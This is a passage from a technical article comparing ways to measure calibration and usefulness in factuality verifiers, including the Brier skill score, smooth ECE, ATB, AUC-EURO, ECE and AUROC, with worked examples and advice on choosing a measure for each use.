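The Brier skill score is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that always outputs the base rate, and negative for one with a larger squared error than that constant. In the ten-claim example it is 1 − 0.1865/0.25 = 0.254, so the verifier's squared error is about a quarter lower than the constant's.

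The skill score also clarifies some earlier results. For the Qwen2.5 models, agreement between sampled answers scores 0.28 and stated confidence scores 0.15. The package detector scores 0.82. Llama 3.2-3B's stated confidence after temperature scaling scores about −0.02, even though its ECE is only 0.047.

On a single test set, the skill score ranks verifiers exactly as the Brier score does, because its denominator is the same for all of them. It also depends heavily on a handful of claims when one class is rare. If 10 of 1,000 claims are false, those 10 account for 99% of the constant prediction's squared error.

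The Brier score has a different weakness, which is that it can rate a useful verifier poorly. A verifier that scores every true claim 0.51 and every false one 0.49 has a Brier score of 0.2401 and a skill score of only 0.04, although recalibration would make it almost perfect. Its AUROC of 1 shows that it ranks every true claim above every false one. The Murphy decomposition separates miscalibration from poor discrimination, but estimating its terms usually requires binning the scores, as expected calibration error does.

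### Smooth ECE

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) measures calibration error without bins, so the result doesn't depend on which side of a bin edge a claim's score falls. At each point on the score scale, it takes a weighted average of the differences between label and score, with weights that shrink gradually with distance from that point. It then averages the absolute values of the results.

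The method sets the width of the weighting by a rule, so the width does not replace the number of bins as an arbitrary choice. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the width is set equal to the smooth ECE it produces, and a simple search finds the value at which the two match. *Smooth ECE* proves that this choice yields a consistent measure, meaning one that stays tied to how far the scores would have to move to become calibrated.

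The verifier that scored true claims 0.53 and false ones 0.47 had an ECE of 0 with 5 or 15 bins and 0.47 with 10 or 20. Its smooth ECE is about 0.105, well below 0.47, because moving every score by 0.03, to 0.5, would make the verifier perfectly calibrated.

That perfectly calibrated alternative is the constant verifier. All its differences sit at one score, half of them +0.5 and half −0.5, so they cancel at any smoothing width and its smooth ECE is 0. When Chidambaram and Ge replaced every confidence with the average accuracy, smooth ECE was 0.0018, the same as ordinary ECE and far below the 0.0260 for temperature scaling. Smooth ECE removes the dependence on bins, but a useless verifier can still score very well on it.

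### A truthful calibration measure

Smoothing also doesn't remove the advantage that constant scores get from sampling noise. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* proves that, for ECE and several continuous alternatives, replacing all the scores with their average never raises the measured error, whatever the labels are.

The paper's alternative is the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. It cuts the range from 0 to 1 at a random point t, adds up the differences between score and label on each side, squares the two sums and adds them. The result is the average over all possible cuts, divided by the square of the number of statements:

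$$\mathrm{ATB}=\frac{1}{N^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\Big(\sum_{p_i<t}(p_i-y_i)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{p_i\ge t}(p_i-y_i)\Big)^2\right]$$

A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes its expected value. ATB is truthful because the variance of a sum of independent labels equals the sum of their variances. When the scores are the true probabilities, the two squared sums therefore have the same expected total wherever the cut falls, so grouping claims together brings no benefit.

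Two independent claims, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, are enough to show the difference. The table gives expected values.

| Measure | Reporting 0.9 and 0.1 | Reporting 0.5 twice |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| ATB | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Giving the claims the same score, instead of their true probabilities, halves the ECE. ATB removes that advantage, but the constant score still does as well as the true probabilities, because all calibrated predictions have the same expected ATB, as the paper proves. ATB's truthfulness therefore removes the incentive to hide information but adds none to reveal it, so ATB can't replace AUROC or the Brier score.

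ATB is better suited to detecting a miscalibrated verifier. On a finite sample, a constant slightly away from the base rate can have a lower expected ECE than the true probabilities, even though the constant is miscalibrated. The true probabilities always have the lower expected ATB.

The guarantee holds on average, so a constant score can still do better on a single test set. In the ten-claim example, ATB is about 0.006 for the original verifier and exactly 0 for a constant 0.5, because exactly half of the claims are factual. The proof also assumes independent labels, which claims from the same passage often don't have.

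### EURO, a measure of usefulness

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, measure the value of the decisions that a score leads to. Their setting is a language model whose outputs a user can trust or ignore, which corresponds to publishing or withholding. EURO stands for expected utility renormalized by the oracle, where the oracle is a verifier that is always right. At a threshold u, with costs that make u the best threshold,

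$$\mathrm{EURO}(u)=\frac{(1-u)\,T_{\text{pub}}+u\,F_{\text{held}}}{(1-u)\,T+u\,F}$$

Here T and F are the numbers of true and false claims, T_pub is the number of true claims published, and F_held is the number of false claims withheld. The value is 1 if every decision is right and 0 if every one is wrong. For the editor, u is 0.9, so the overconfident verifier scores 0.75. The calibrated verifier and the constant both score 0.90, because the editor withholds every claim when using either one.

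AUC-EURO averages this over all thresholds. Subramani and colleagues illustrate it with a model that is right half the time. An oracle gets an AUC-EURO of 1 and a constant 0.5 gets 0.75, although both have the same ECE. A verifier that gives 0.75 to every correct output and 0.25 to every wrong one has the worst ECE of the four verifiers, 0.25, even though any threshold between those two scores would separate correct outputs from wrong ones perfectly.

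They present EURO as accounting for risk in a way that the Brier score doesn't, which is true at a single threshold or over a chosen range. Averaged over all thresholds on balanced data, the formula reduces to 1 minus the Brier score, so AUC-EURO adds nothing there. On unbalanced data, the two measures weight the thresholds differently. By the formula, a verifier that always outputs the base rate gets 0.75 on balanced data and about 0.86 when 90% of claims are true. AUC-EURO therefore needs this constant verifier's score printed beside it, as the Brier score does.

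They tested six language models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a classifier on its internal activity to predict whether its output was correct, and compared the classifier with the probability the model assigned to its own output, before and after recalibration. The table shows averages on a task where the models had to call software tools with the right arguments.

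| Source of the score | Smooth ECE | AUC-EURO |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| The same, recalibrated with a histogram | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| The same, recalibrated with a kernel | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Classifier on internal activity | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Constant at the training accuracy | 0.001 | 0.777 |

Recalibration cut smooth ECE by a factor of ten but left the scores about as useful as a constant. The classifier is clearly more useful, even though its smooth ECE is higher.

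Subramani and colleagues also mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the classifier's inputs. AUC-EURO fell from 0.873 with no noise to 0.778 with only noise, the same value as the constant's. Smooth ECE stayed between 0.05 and 0.06, so an evaluator using only smooth ECE would have missed the loss of all useful information.

The results are less impressive on summaries of scientific papers, where the classifiers got an AUC-EURO of 0.77 to 0.78. About 22% of those summaries counted as correct, and giving every summary a constant score equal to that share would get roughly 0.79.

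### The case for keeping ECE

ECE is easy to interpret. A value of 0.20 means that, after binning, the scores differ from the observed frequencies by an average of 20 percentage points. A Brier score of 0.2275 has no such direct interpretation, and an ATB of 0.006 is even harder to interpret. Dropping ECE would also make it harder to compare results with the many earlier papers that report it, though such comparisons are only safe when the bins and definitions match.

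ECE can also separate verifiers that AUROC can't. The overconfident and calibrated verifiers have the same AUROC, but the overconfident one has an ECE of 0.20 and the calibrated one has an ECE of 0.

The technical complaints may also matter less in practice than in constructed examples. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines how fundamental ECE's sudden jumps are and how much they affect existing results. In the image experiment by Chidambaram and Ge, which used 40,000 test images, ordinary and smooth ECE were within 0.001 of each other for four of the five methods and 0.010 apart for the fifth. Verifier test sets are usually much smaller and their scores often repeat, so the two measures may not agree as closely there.

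In a position paper, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score, and that reviewers should treat its absence as a gap in the method. They found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration in public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The earlier GPT-4 report had included one. They call the review an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed cases. For tasks with clear right answers, a calibration score requires only a confidence and a correctness label for each question, and most benchmarks already supply or allow both.

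Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers improve what they measure, and that calibration gets worse in training because hardly anyone measures it. That is a good reason to report calibration, but also a reason not to report ECE alone. Developers who trained models to lower ECE on a leaderboard could easily do so by giving every answer the model's average accuracy as its confidence. They recognise that predicting overall accuracy pushes ECE towards zero and that the Brier score is proper, yet their proposal leaves the choice of calibration score open. Reporting a Brier skill score with ECE beside it would meet their demand without rewarding constant confidence.

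### Choosing a measure for the use

*Ranking claims for review.* An editor who has time to check only some of the claims starts with the lowest scores, so only the order of the scores matters. If the number of claims to be checked is known, the most direct measure is the share of them that are false. In the ten-claim example, three of the four lowest-scored claims are false, a share of 0.75. If the number varies from day to day, Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC. Calibration makes no difference for this use, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it more useful for deployment than AUROC.

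*Blocking at a threshold.* When the relative harm of each kind of error is known, the evaluator should measure the harm from decisions made at the blocking threshold. Flores and colleagues use net benefit, which for the editor is the share of claims that are true and published, minus nine times the share that are false and published. The overconfident verifier gets 0.375 − 9 × 0.125 = −0.75. Withholding everything gets 0, so the editor would do better without the verifier. EURO at 0.9 leads to the same conclusion. ECE can mislead here because it counts calibration errors that don't affect any decision. Suppose a verifier gives 0.95 to half the claims, of which 95% are true, and 0.2 to the other half, of which 40% are true. Its ECE is 0.10, but at a threshold of 0.9 the editor correctly publishes the first group and withholds the second. If the editor knows only a range for the threshold,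 the Brier score restricted to that range is better.

The operators of a website that prints "95% likely to be true" beside a claim can't know what each reader will do with that number, so no single threshold applies. The Brier skill score works well here because it covers all thresholds and exposes a verifier that gives every claim the same probability. The evaluation should also include ECE, computed on the factuality score and reported with its noise floor, because readers will take the printed percentage literally. With the overconfident verifier, a quarter of the claims labelled 95% would be false.
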